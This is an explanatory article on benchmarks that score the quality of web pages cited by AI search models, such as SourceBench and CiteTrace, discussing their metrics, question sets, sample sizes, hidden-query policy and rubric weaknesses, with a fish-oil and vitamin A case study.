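# Measuring the quality of the web sources that AI answers cite

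## Why the cited page needs a score of its own

A search-augmented language model searches the web while it answers a question and links to pages it used. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity all sell such models. The links let a reader check the answer against its evidence. Researchers have mostly graded the answers, and sometimes the match between an answer and the pages behind it. A source-level benchmark takes a question and the web addresses in the answer, and scores the pages themselves. In the first half of 2026, two research groups built instruments that grade cited pages, SourceBench and CiteTrace.

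### From a question to a link

Companies that sell web search to developers document each step from question to link. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, part of the manual for its Claude models, uses the example of a user asking when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The model first decides whether to search. Anthropic says Claude searches for things that change, such as prices and news, and answers from its training on established facts. Shannon's birth date seems to be an established fact, but the model searches for it in this example. It writes the query "claude shannon birth date", and the search tool returns results, each with an address, a title, some content and the date of the last update. The model uses these to write a sentence saying that Shannon was born on 30 April 1916 in Petoskey, Michigan. The sentence comes with a link to his Wikipedia page and an excerpt from it of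 up to 150 characters.

Harder questions take more searches. Anthropic estimates one to three for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison. AWS's *Web Search*, the documentation for Amazon's equivalent tool, describes a model that rewords its query after seeing the first results and searches again before it answers. Some models can also open a page and look for text within it, as OpenAI's *Web search* describes for its reasoning models.

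So a single answer leaves behind three sets of pages, usually of different sizes. A retrieved page is one whose address came back from a search. A visited page is one the model actually opened or read. A cited page, or cited source, is one whose address appears in the final answer. Retrieval does not guarantee reading: in newer versions of Anthropic's tool, the model writes code that filters the results, and whatever the code throws out never reaches the model's working text. Nor does reading guarantee a link. OpenAI offers developers a list of every address the model consulted, and warns that this list is often longer than the list of citations, which shows only the most relevant pages. (The same documentation calls the addresses on the longer list both "retrieved" and "consulted", so an outsider cannot always tell which pages the model opened.)

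SourceBench grades only cited pages, not pages that a model visited but did not link to. This makes sense if the aim is to grade what the reader gets. However, it misses poor pages that shaped the answer but were not linked, and a company could raise its score by linking more selectively while its model kept reading the same material.

### Four things to measure

A grader can check whether the Shannon answer is correct, that is, whether Shannon was born on that day in that town. To do this, the grader needs the right answer from another source.

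A grader can check an answer's fidelity, meaning whether it says what the cited page says. The result can depend on how much of the page the grader sees. The excerpt in Anthropic's example covers the date but ends before any mention of Petoskey. A grader who saw only the excerpt could confirm half of the answer's sentence, and would need the whole page to judge the rest.

Relevance also matters, meaning whether the page helps answer the user's question. A biography of Shannon plainly does, but a page on information theory might mention him a dozen times without helping to answer it.

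Source quality is a separate question. It covers whether the page is accurate, who wrote it, who owns the site, when it was last updated, and whether this type of source is credible enough for the subject. The last of these, suitability, depends on the question as well as the page. For example, Wikipedia is good enough for a birthday, but most people would want a different source for a drug dose.

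An answer can score well on one of these measures and poorly on another. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey of systems that give retrieved text to a language model, notes that an answer can be faithful to a page that is wrong. The reverse also happens. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* reports that models tested on CiteVQA, a benchmark from Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, could answer questions about PDFs correctly while citing the wrong place as the source. CiteVQA uses PDFs rather than web pages, but the gap between answering correctly and citing correctly is the same.

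The four overlap in practice. SourceBench counts relevance as part of a page's quality and also grades the page's factual accuracy, which is different from the accuracy of the answer. CiteTrace includes both fidelity and suitability in one framework. "Citation quality" can therefore refer to different combinations of properties, and a ranking based on it is hard to interpret without knowing which ones it combines.

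### What the earlier tests score

The best-known tests grade the answer. HotpotQA (2018) has questions that require facts from more than one document, and Humanity's Last Exam (2025) has very hard questions across many disciplines. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classes both as tests of the final answer's accuracy. A model that got the right answer from a scam site would lose no points on such a test.

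Another family of tools came out of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model is given fetched text before it writes. *Ragas* (2023) proposed three measures, each computed by prompting a language model. Faithfulness is high when a reader could infer the answer's claims from the retrieved text. For answer relevance, the model writes questions that the answer would fit, and the score depends on how close these are to the real question. For context relevance, the model picks out the sentences in the retrieved text that are crucial to the question, so padding lowers the score. ARES, a later framework, trains specialised judges on synthetic data to do much the same job. These tools are useful when the documents are already trustworthy, such as a company's own manuals, but that can't be assumed on the open web. A page from a shop selling miracle cures will do well on all three measures if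 it is on topic, free of padding and faithfully summarised.

The study that came closest to the links was by Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They put 1,450 questions to each of four products of the time, Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, and had 34 people judge the results. They defined two measures. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements about the world that the linked pages fully support. Citation precision is the share of links that support the statement they sit beside:

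precision = (T_fs + T_ps) / N

Here N is the number of links in the answer, and T_fs is the number that fully support their statement on their own. T_ps is the number of links to pages that fully support a statement only in combination. For example, if a sentence claims that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and one linked page supports only the claim about cardiovascular health while another supports only the claim about cholesterol, both links count toward T_ps.

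On average, the linked pages fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of links supported their sentence. Those figures describe products from early 2023 and are now out of date. The study's definitions are less dated, but they leave out the quality of the cited page, as one of its examples shows. An answer about the James Webb Space Telescope stated that the telescope had taken the first direct image of an exoplanet, and linked to an article on NASA's site. NASA is an excellent source on its own telescope, but the annotators correctly marked the link as a failure because the article did not support the claim. By the same rule, an advertisement that contained the sentence would count as a success.

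### Two instruments that grade the page

Jin and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, San Diego, published SourceBench in February 2026 to fill this gap. In May, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), a team mainly from South Korean universities, introduced CiteTrace in *Verified Misguidance*. They describe it as a dataset that links each question to the answer's sentences and the pages those sentences cite.

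| | SourceBench | CiteTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Built by | Jin and colleagues | Seo and colleagues |
| Questions | 100, from five existing datasets | 11,200, from 28 Stack Exchange communities |
| Systems | 12: eight language models, Google Search and three AI search tools | Ten language models from five companies |
| Items graded | 3,996 sources | 761,495 citations |
| Input | Question and cited addresses | Question, citing sentence and text of the cited page |
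| Output | Eight metrics, each scored 1 to 5 | Three dimensions, each scored 1 to 5 |

Three of SourceBench's eight metrics assess a page's content for relevance, factual accuracy and objectivity. The other five, called page signals, cover how fresh the page is, whether it has an accountable author, whether its owner is open about who they are, the site's reputation, and how clear the layout is. A language model reads the page and scores it using written rules.

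SourceBench scores cited pages without using the answer's text, so Jin and colleagues can rank Google Search alongside GPT-5 by grading Google's top five results as if an answer had cited them. Without the answer's text, however, SourceBench cannot measure whether an answer represents its sources faithfully. If a model attaches an invented claim to an excellent page, the page still gets excellent marks. Yiying Zhang, the corresponding author, is also affiliated with GenseeAI, whose search tool is one of the twelve systems tested, which bears on how far to trust the rankings.

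The team has since opened the benchmark to outside developers through WukLab's *SourceBench Leaderboard for cited source quality in generative engines*. Developers can give the team access to their model or, failing that, send a set of answers with the URLs they cite. The team does the grading itself, on questions it keeps hidden. WukLab's code release, *SourceBench*, includes a public set of questions for anyone who wants to run the test themselves.

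CiteTrace needs more from each citation because it checks sentences against pages. Seo and colleagues sent every question to all ten models within the same 15 days in March and April 2026, then fetched the linked pages. Their three dimensions are intent–purpose alignment, source suitability and fidelity. Intent–purpose alignment is whether the page's purpose fits what the user wanted, which it doesn't if a request for a fact leads to a sales pitch. A score of 1 or 2 on any dimension counts as a failure.

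The two totals in the table are not directly comparable. CiteTrace's 761,495 is a count of citations, so a page that several answers link to counts several times. The team was able to fetch 231,105 distinct pages from those citations. SourceBench's 3,996 works out to a little over three pages per question and system, but it gives each page eight scores, and that detail partly makes up for the smaller scale.

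Seo and colleagues also object that SourceBench judges every page by the same rubric, whatever its subject. In their own scheme, a wiki or forum gets a 5 for programming, where sites like Stack Overflow carry authority, and a 1 for medicine. The objection seems right, but their suitability mark depends only on the subject and the type of publisher, so a careful doctor's blog and a reckless one both get a 1.

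Both instruments graded models that are no longer the newest, including GPT-5. OpenAI now points developers to a GPT-6 model for web search.

### Fish oil and vitamin A

One of CiteTrace's questions, taken from Stack Exchange's Medical Sciences community, is how much vitamin A a gram of fish oil contains. The answer matters because too much vitamin A is harmful and people take fish oil every day. All ten models concluded that ordinary fish-oil supplements contain a negligible amount and should not be confused with cod liver oil, so they would all get the same score on a test of correctness.

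But the models linked to different kinds of pages. According to Seo and colleagues, Anthropic's two models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while the Google and Perplexity models cited marketing blogs. The paper also reports failure rates of 0% for Anthropic's models and 80–100% for the others. These are rates of fidelity failure, where the linked page does not properly support the sentence that cites it, and not the share of bad pages. Google's and Perplexity's models had 17 such failures in 20 citations, and Anthropic's had none in six. The write-up of the case does not count page types for each model, and the case includes only 48 citations in all, so it serves only as an illustration.

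The example is still useful because it combines two faults, and we can imagine fixing only one. If the Google and Perplexity models had copied their blogs accurately, there would be no fidelity failures, and the answers would get full marks on the 2023 measures. But the reader's evidence about a supplement's safety would still be a marketing page. Only a score for the page itself would reflect that, and in the larger data, fidelity and source quality do not always go together.

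Citing poor pages may have done no harm on this question, since all ten answers agreed and a good page would have led to the same answer. But the person asking sees only one answer and its links, and does not know that ten models agree. Researchers also cannot rely on grading correctness alone, because most of what people type into these systems has no answer key.

The case for grading cited pages is weaker when little is at stake, because readers may reasonably trust a system with a good enough record on small things, and they rarely open the links anyway. These reasons count for much less with medical questions, because a good average doesn't show which particular answer is wrong. To find that out, the reader has to open the link, and then it matters whether the page comes from a health institute or a marketing department.

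## Choosing the questions

The questions determine which pages a benchmark grades. A system that finds excellent laptop reviews but terrible legal advice could still score well on a benchmark without legal questions. CiteTrace's fish-oil question came from a community that discusses medicine, but SourceBench has no medical set. Jin and colleagues drew its queries at random, 20 from each of five datasets built for other purposes.

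### Five borrowed datasets

The shopping queries come from VACOS_NLQ, a 2021 collection of product requests written in everyday language, for research on online shopping. One asks for a smaller laptop for older games and word processing, preferably with a solid-state drive (SSD). Another asks for a short trenchcoat under $50. A good source for the laptop query would be a review by someone who tested several models and lists the drive in each. Jin and colleagues use a review of this kind as a worked example for their LLM judge, the language model that applies the scoring rules. The review gets 5 out of 5 for factual accuracy because its claims rest on lab tests, and 4 for relevance because its summary leaves out the SSD. A page about trenchcoats gets a 3 for relevance because it doesn't address the request for a short coat.

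The multi-hop queries, in which one fact leads to the next, come from HotpotQA, a dataset built to test whether a system can combine passages from Wikipedia. An invented example is "Which river runs through the town where Claude Shannon was born?" A biography gives the town, Petoskey, and a page about Petoskey gives the Bear River. A good source is a reliable reference page for one of the steps, and a good answer links to a page for each step.

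For factuality, SourceBench uses Pinocchio, a set of 20,000 questions. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built it for *Towards Understanding Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* to find out how much models know from training alone. They tested whether models can combine facts, keep up with facts that change, notice small differences between statements and resist misleading examples. SourceBench uses the questions as claims to check on the web. A simple, invented example is whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. The best source would be a primary one, such as an Australian government site, or a fact-checker's article that links to primary evidence.

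The argumentative queries come from *DebateQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 2,941 debatable questions. *DebateQA* pairs each question with several human-annotated partial answers that cover different points of view. It uses these to score whether an answer represents the range of opinion, and also scores whether the answer acknowledges the dispute. SourceBench's "Can yoga really detoxify your body?" probably comes from this dataset, judging by its number in the list.

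It is harder to say what a good source is for a debate, because the reader needs a good collection of pages. Two strong essays from opposite sides might be more useful than two bland overviews. But SourceBench scores pages one at a time, and its objectivity metric marks down a page that pushes one side, so the essays would get the lower score. (For yoga, a doctor's explanation of what the liver and kidneys do might be better than either.)

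The last set, social question-and-answer, comes from Quora Question Pairs, which Quora released in 2017 for a competition on the data-science site Kaggle. Competitors had to predict whether two questions meant the same thing, so the questions didn't need answers. Sun, Abzaliev and colleagues later used the same collection in *DELPHI* to study how models handle controversial issues, and warned that its age poses problems.

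SourceBench's query about evaluating AUC in Apache Mahout probably comes from the Quora set. AUC measures how well a classifier separates two groups, and Mahout is a machine-learning library, so the best source is Mahout's own documentation. But many people go to Quora to ask about personal experience, and for those questions a forum thread can be more useful than any official page. A single "social" category covers both kinds of question.

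Jin and colleagues describe all 100 questions as real-world queries. That description fits the Quora questions, which people posted because they wanted an answer, but it fits the HotpotQA questions less well, because paid annotators wrote them while looking at Wikipedia articles.

### How scores vary with the question

Jin and colleagues combine the eight metrics into a weighted score out of 100, which they report for each system and query type. The averages below are simple means of the twelve systems' scores.

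| Query type | Dataset | Average | Lowest system | Highest system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative | DebateQA | 84.2 | 79.4 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 90.4 (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Factuality | Pinocchio | 83.6 | 77.7 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 89.0 (GPT-5) |
| Shopping | VACOS_NLQ | 80.7 | 77.1 (Google Search) | 85.6 (GPT-5) |
| Social | Quora Question Pairs | 76.8 | 72.4 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 87.8 (GPT-5) |
| Multi-hop | HotpotQA | 75.4 | 68.3 (Tavily) | 88.3 (GPT-5) |

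Multi-hop queries have the lowest relevance scores of the five types. Jin and colleagues call this a critical limitation in all the systems, but the metric may explain part of it. A page gets a 5 for relevance only if it resolves the user's need with no further lookup, which no page can do when the question needs two pages. A biography that correctly gives Shannon's birthplace is the right result for the first step, but it would still lose marks because it doesn't mention the river. Scoring all of an answer's pages together would show how much of the low relevance comes from bad searching.

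Shopping queries lead to the freshest pages and the worst layouts, probably because shops and review sites update their pages constantly and earn money from advertisements and sales links. In one of the judge's worked examples, a PCMag laptop page gets a 2 for layout, partly because it has more than 20 prompts to buy something.

Factuality queries lead to pages with the best scores for author, owner and site reputation and the lowest for freshness. A low freshness score isn't necessarily a fault, because an old page from a reliable institution may be the best one available for a settled fact. Social queries lead to fresh pages that are less objective.

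The paper says that shopping queries score highest on factual accuracy, and a few sentences later that factuality queries do. It reports only total scores for each query type, so readers can't check which is right.

The text of SourceBench wrongly says that GPT-5 ranks first on all five query types. In the table, Grok 4.1 Fast beats it on argumentative queries, 90.35 to 90.19. The gap is too small to matter in itself, but it shows how much the overall result depends on the mix of questions. GPT-5 beats Grok by 10.3 points on multi-hop queries and 9.0 on social ones. If SourceBench had contained only argumentative and shopping queries, GPT-5 would have averaged 87.9 and Grok 87.4.

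Other systems' rankings vary even more by query type. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks second of twelve on multi-hop queries and last on argumentative ones. Exa, an AI search tool, ranks third on argumentative queries and eleventh on multi-hop ones. A company could make either product look good or bad by choosing which types of questions to ask.

### What twenty questions can show

Twenty questions per type are enough to reveal large differences between systems, but not small ones. Suppose the gap between two systems varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 10 points. (Jin and colleagues do not publish the real figure, so this is only an illustration.) The standard error of the average gap is then

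SE = s / √n = 10 / √20 ≈ 2.2 points

where s is the standard deviation and n is the number of questions. Chance could easily move the average by two standard errors, or about 4.5 points, in either direction. On that assumption, GPT-5's leads over the runner-up on shopping (1.1 points) and factuality (2.4) could be luck. Its leads on multi-hop (9.2) and social queries (8.6) would probably survive a new set of questions. With 400 questions per type, the same margin would shrink to one point.

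A system can return different links each time it is asked the same question, but the calculation treats them as fixed. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) sent 100 queries to Google twice at the same time and compared the sources. They used rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list and ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Ordinary Google results scored 0.86. AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google puts above its results, scored 0.69, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.52.

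The team then made trivial edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or adding a question mark. The overlap fell to 0.49 for AI Overviews and to 0.74 for ordinary results. Gemini's overlap hardly changed, at 0.50, but its lists were already unstable. So a benchmark that uses each question once, in one wording, records one of many lists the system might have produced. The pages on different lists may be equally good, so the scores may not change much, but the only way to find out is to repeat the questions.

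Another weakness is that the datasets are old. The Quora questions are at least nine years old and the HotpotQA questions eight. Even the 2021 shopping set is dated, since hardly anyone needs to ask for an SSD now that almost every new laptop has one. Developers have also had years to train models on these public datasets. If a model can already answer a HotpotQA question without searching, it may only need to find a page that confirms the answer, which is easier than finding the answer to a user's new question.

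### What the hundred questions leave out

Jin and colleagues argue that source quality matters most in financial analysis, medicine and law, but none of their five datasets focuses on these fields. Some relevant questions appear by chance, such as the yoga query, but too few to support a separate score.

This gap probably makes the systems look better than they would on high-stakes topics. Seo and colleagues compared ordinary topics with those that Google calls "Your Money or Your Life", such as health and finance, where bad information can do serious harm. For most of the ten models they tested, the share of citations to unsuitable types of source was nearly twice as high on the high-stakes topics.

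Breaking news is also missing, because a fixed list of old questions can't include it. Grossman and colleagues describe people searching for the winner of Jake Paul's December 2025 fight with the boxer Anthony Joshua hours before it took place. Google's AI Overview named Paul as the winner. Only one of the several sources it cited supported this, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. No good sources about the result existed yet, so the right response was to say that the fight hadn't happened.

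Local questions need yet another kind of source. Grossman and colleagues included 1,000, such as where to get a free rabies shot near Alicante in Spain, for which the ideal page might belong to a small clinic or a town council. SourceBench's rules give a small business with no known reputation 3 out of 5 for site authority, so local questions would test whether its scoring works for little-known sites.

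Every sample query that Jin and colleagues print is in English, although Pinocchio covers several languages. Each query also stands alone, whereas people who use chat assistants often ask follow-up questions. After reading about vitamin A in fish oil, someone might type "and if I'm pregnant?" The system then has to work out what the question is about before it can search, and a mistake could lead it to excellent pages on the wrong subject.

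### Other ways to choose

For CiteTrace, Seo and colleagues chose only Stack Exchange communities where a good answer needs expert knowledge, companies have a commercial reason to influence what people believe, and the questions affect real decisions about safety, cost or design. They left out entertainment and general-interest communities, as well as those where questions have a single correct answer. The chosen communities cover medicine, law and personal finance as well as programming.

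The dataset includes 400 questions from each community, whatever its size. Sampling in proportion to size would have filled it with programming questions from Stack Overflow. Equal samples allow comparisons between subjects, but the overall average doesn't describe what a typical user sees, because it weights all communities equally. The three conditions also raise the failure rates, since they select for subjects where marketing competes with expertise. That is a sensible way to find problems, but the rates are not estimates for all web searches.

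Grossman and colleagues use queries that are closer to ordinary searches. Of their 11,500 main queries, 5,000 are a representative sample of what people typed into a search engine. The rest come from eight smaller sets, including product searches, debates, local queries and requests for explanations from Reddit. Some sets are variations on others. For example, 1,000 questions appear both as full sentences and as keywords, such as "when was the first cell phone call made" and "first cell phone call". AI Overviews appeared for 86.2% of the full questions and 76.5% of the keyword versions, which shows that wording affects whether there are any AI citations to grade.

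The type of query has an even larger effect. AI Overviews appeared for 94.6% of the Reddit explanations, 51.5% of the representative queries and 17.4% of the Amazon product searches. To compare sources fairly, the team could use only the 7,439 queries for which ordinary search, AI Overviews and Gemini all returned sources. Google's decisions about when to show an AI Overview therefore partly determined the sample.

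For a separate set of fast-moving questions, the team took 863 trending topics from Google Trends and ran the main query and one related query for each. AI Overviews appeared for only 8.1% of these, and for 4.8% of those that had started trending within the past five days. Google may be holding them back while facts are uncertain, which would make the Jake Paul mistake less common than it looks. In another set, the team asked what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up, was known for, and AI Overviews appeared 93.8% of the time.

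A third approach is to write questions specifically for the study. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined 100 templates, such as a request to rank the best products from 1 to 10, with ten consumer topics. The resulting 1,000 queries differ only in template and topic, but they are less natural than the questions people usually type. For a separate test, the researchers wrote 300 more natural queries about consumer electronics, with 100 each for people who want to learn something, compare products or buy.

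The AI systems gave 59–86% of their citations to independent media and reviewers when the user was comparing products, and 52–68% to companies' own sites when the user wanted to buy. SourceBench's shopping set covers both product search and purchase guidance, so its single shopping score depends on how many of the 20 queries are of each kind.

The right sample depends on the purpose of the study. A representative log is best for estimating what people see, while CiteTrace's selection is better for finding where systems fail. SourceBench's five equal sets are useful for comparing types of question, but 20 questions per set is too few for precise comparisons. Scores from different designs shouldn't be compared, even if both are presented as measures of citation quality.

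### The same claim from a sceptic and a believer

People also ask about the same subject with different assumptions, which could affect what a system searches for. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, using 100 claims that fact-checking organisations had examined, 20 each on health, climate change, the Russia–Ukraine war, US politics and local matters around the world.

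The team put each claim to four assistants in six wordings. Three were phrased as a fact-checker might ask, such as "Is it true that" followed by the claim. The other three were phrased as if by someone who already believed the claim, such as "From what I have seen, it is likely that" followed by the claim and a request for more details. This made 600 conversations with each assistant. The team used the assistants' ordinary web pages, with search switched on, to get answers close to what users see.

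Before running the test, the team had a language model reword the claims to keep the assistants from finding the fact-check that each claim came from. Between two and five of the original articles still turned up for each assistant. Questions from Stack Exchange or Quora carry the same risk, because the thread where someone first asked the question may still be online.

Vykopal and colleagues judged the sources using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates the reliability of news outlets, along with lists of fact-checkers and other types of site. The table shows the share of citations that went to low-credibility sites.

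| Assistant | Asked by a fact-checker | Asked by a believer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.81% | 2.73% |
| GPT-5 | 1.87% | 2.20% |
| Perplexity | 0.76% | 0.63% |
| Qwen Chat | 1.03% | 1.10% |

GPT-4o's rate rose by half when the user seemed to believe the claim, but the margins of error overlap, and the other differences are smaller. Across all four assistants, the team found no significant effect on low-credibility citations, but did find a small, significant drop of about 1.6 percentage points in the share of credible ones. That drop is uncertain because both figures in that row of the results table also appear higher up as differences between assistants, which looks like a copying mistake.

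The design may also have hidden part of the effect. One of the fact-checker's three wordings begins "Given that" and then states the claim as if it were true, which sounds more like a believer. Some of the claims are also true, such as the claim that Kamala Harris was an original backer of the Green New Deal in 2019, and there is no reason to expect a believer in a true claim to be shown worse sites. A cleaner test would use only false claims and wordings that clearly separate the two roles.

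The subject mattered more than the attitude. GPT-4o's low-credibility rate was 1.26% on health and 4.55% on the Russia–Ukraine war, where many of the bad links led to Russian propaganda sites. Only 65.6% of Qwen Chat's citations on local claims were credible, compared with 90.3% on health. Some of that gap may come from the ratings, since a list of about 8,000 sites will miss many small local outlets.

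On this evidence, a benchmark with limited space should cover more subjects before it varies the attitudes expressed in its questions. Still, wording the same question for both a sceptic and a believer takes little extra work. SourceBench's "Can yoga really detoxify your body?" is a sceptic's question. A believer would ask how yoga detoxifies the body, and might get an answer that cites a yoga studio's page.

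### Why some questions stay secret

Anyone who knows a benchmark's questions can prepare for them. With SourceBench this would be easy, because the judge's instructions are public. A developer could collect candidate pages for each question, score them with the same instructions and make the model link to the highest-scoring ones. The model's score would go up, but users with other questions would get the same links as before.

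To prevent this, the team split the 100 queries into 65 public ones and 35 hidden ones. According to SourceBench's *Query Split Policy v1*, each of the five types has 13 public and 7 hidden queries, so both parts have the same mix. WukLab's official leaderboard uses only the hidden queries. Jin and colleagues keep the full list out of their code release because anyone who had it could identify the hidden queries by removing the public ones.

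The drawback is a smaller test. If the gap between two systems again has a standard deviation of 10 points across questions, the margin of two standard errors is about 3.4 points for all 35 questions and 7.6 points for the seven of each type. An official result for shopping or debate queries alone would be nearly meaningless unless the gap were very large.

The hidden questions are also hard to keep secret. When the team sends one to a model running on a company's own computers, the company can record it. A developer who chooses to submit a file of answers and links would have to see the questions first. The twelve systems in the original study had probably received the hidden questions already, because the team took them from the benchmark's existing pool of 100 queries. Replacing the hidden questions regularly would help with all of these problems and let the team add newer questions and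 the missing subjects.

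## Scoring what the page says: relevance, accuracy and objectivity

SourceBench gives the content of each page linked in an answer separate scores from 1 to 5 for relevance, accuracy and objectivity. Relevance depends on the question, accuracy on the page's claims, and objectivity mostly on its tone. Jin and colleagues define the top, middle and bottom scores roughly as follows.

| Metric | 5 | 3 | 1 |
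|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Full, direct answer that leaves nothing more to look up | Right topic, but misses what the user specifically wanted | Irrelevant, broken or in the wrong language |
| Accuracy | Backs its claims with primary sources, such as government or scientific ones | Plausible, but offers no evidence or links | Demonstrably false, dangerous or debunked |
| Objectivity | Clinical or academic, with several viewpoints and no emotional language | Openly opinionated, but grounded in facts | Hate speech, fear-mongering or incoherent text |

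### Grading a page about trenchcoats

The instructions for the LLM judge include three worked examples. In one, a trenchcoat page gets a 3 for relevance because it doesn't address the request for a short coat.

A page that recommended several short coats at current prices below the user's $50 limit would get a 5. If the prices were from last winter, it would probably get a 4, the score for a page that is slightly outdated or lacks minor details.

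The page also scores 3 for accuracy. Nothing on it is false, but it offers only common knowledge, without links. No government agency reviews trenchcoats, so it's not obvious what better evidence would be. But first-hand testing can count as much as a link to a primary source, since the laptop review got its 5 for lab tests.

The tone is professional but slightly promotional, which earns a 4 for objectivity. That makes 10 marks out of 15 for a page that the instructions themselves label "GEO/Thin Content". (GEO is presumably generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing pages so that AI systems will cite them.)

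The third example is Apache Mahout's official documentation. It gets a 5 for relevance and accuracy but only a 3 for objectivity, even though the notes describe it as clinical, the rubric's own word for a 5. It loses marks for boilerplate, which is a matter of layout, yet a separate example on layout gives the same page a 5 because its menus are standard. As a result, a thin shopping page scores higher on objectivity than an official manual. With so few examples to go by, the judge may well mark down other technical documentation in the same way.

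### Relevance when one page isn't enough

It is reasonable to expect one page to answer the trenchcoat query, but not a two-step question. Suppose three systems all answer "the Bear River" to the earlier invented question about which river runs through Claude Shannon's birthplace, but each links to a different page. The marks below are guesses based on the rubric's wording.

| Linked pages | Relevance marks | Average | Can the reader check the answer? |
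|---|---|---|---|
| A biography that names Petoskey, and a page about Petoskey that names the river | 3 and 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Two biographies that name Petoskey | 3 and 3 | 3 | No |
| One trivia page that states both facts | 5 | 5 | Yes, if they trust the trivia page |

The first two systems get the same average, although only the first gives the reader the whole chain. The third scores highest, even if the trivia page copied its facts from pages like the first system's. Some question sets rule out the third case on purpose. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) describes a way to generate multi-hop questions under the requirement that no single passage fully answers them. Even a perfect search would rarely earn a 5 on such questions.

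Researchers who grade fidelity have a way around this, which is to judge an answer's links together. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built a benchmark called ALCE that uses a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. The model first reads all the passages that a statement cites and decides whether together they support it. If they do, it tests each citation separately. A citation is irrelevant only if both of these are true:

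1. The passage doesn't support the statement by itself.
2. The remaining passages still support the statement without it.

Suppose an answer states that Shannon's birthplace, Petoskey, lies on the Bear River, and cites a biography of Shannon and a page about Petoskey. Neither page can support the statement alone, but both count as relevant because the biography gives his birthplace and the other page gives the town's location. If the answer also cited a page on information theory, that page would count as irrelevant, because it can't support the statement alone and the other two pages support it without it.

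The rule fails when two pages contain the same fact. If the answer cites both biographies and the Petoskey page, removing either biography still leaves enough evidence, so the rule rejects both, although the reader needs one of them. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) identifies this flaw and proposes also counting a citation if adding it to some insufficient group of the other citations makes that group sufficient. Adding either biography to the Petoskey page does this, so both count. The original rule is still in use, for example in *InsightRAG* (2026), which concerns the automatic writing of scientific surveys.

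SourceBench can't borrow either version directly, because it ignores the answer's statements. It could count the steps in the question instead. *Are We on the Right Way for Assessing Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2025) treats a multi-hop search as successful only if it finds at least one evidence page for every step. As a score, this would be

coverage = steps that at least one cited page supplies / all steps in the question

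The first system would score 2/2 and the second 1/2. Someone would have to write out the steps, but SourceBench has only 20 multi-hop questions. The list should contain facts rather than approved pages. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), a study of long documents that repeat information, shows that an answer key with a single correct location counts valid citations as errors. A list of approved pages would have the same problem, because information is repeated far more across the web than within any document.

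A coverage score would be easy to game without a penalty for irrelevant links. Liu and colleagues pointed out that an answer citing every page on the internet would have high recall. The penalty shouldn't apply to every duplicate, because readers may want several sources for something like medical advice, as Gao and colleagues note.

Coverage also suits some questions better than others. Jin and colleagues traced the searches behind one laptop query and found that the search tool Tavily returned more pages that focused on a single requirement, while Gensee's pages covered all of them. A list of small laptops and a list of laptops that run older games don't answer the query unless the same laptop appears on both, so for shopping it's fair to prefer a page that covers every requirement. The best fix is probably to keep the existing relevance mark and report coverage next to it for multi-hop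 questions.

### Accurate, or easy to check?

A relevant page can still be untrustworthy, and readers may not be able to tell from the answer. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) found that open web search answers with flagged sources were no worse than the others on fluency, topicality or scope.

SourceBench's accuracy mark should catch bad pages of this kind, but it combines whether the claims are true with whether the page shows evidence for them. If a bicycle mechanic correctly explained why a chain keeps slipping but included no links, the page would probably get a 3. A page with a plausible but wrong explanation might also get a 3, unless the judge recognised the mistake. If the wrong page also linked to a university study that didn't support it, it might get a 5, because the judge receives the text of the page but not of anything it links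 to.

The rubric also uses agreement with experts as a guide to truth. A page that matches the consensus and cites news reports gets a 4, and one that promotes a fringe theory gets a 2. This usually works because most fringe theories are wrong, but it penalizes the occasional page that is right before everyone else.

There is still a good case for rewarding pages that cite evidence, because most readers can't tell whether a medical claim is true by reading it, and a link to the original study gives them a way to check. But a reader who sees a high score for "factual accuracy" will assume that someone checked the facts. Separate scores for truth and verifiability would be clearer.

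The accuracy score would be the harder one to give. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had specialists in fields such as journalism and policy grade AI models' answers about the news. The specialists' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.83 on what type of source an answer cited but only 0.39 on whether a claim was true. They mostly disagreed about how strict to be. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and experts could reasonably differ on whether the evidence supported "most". The raters were supposed to call a claim false only when evidence clearly contradicted it, so a plausible claim without support would pass, whereas SourceBench would give it a 3.

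This makes one of SourceBench's results look odd. On 45 test pages, the judge's accuracy marks differed from the human graders' by an average of 0.37 points, the smallest gap for any of the eight metrics. Web pages may simply be easier to grade than political claims. Or the judge and the graders may both have been looking mainly for links and famous names, which are easy to spot. The two studies measure agreement differently, so this is only a suspicion.

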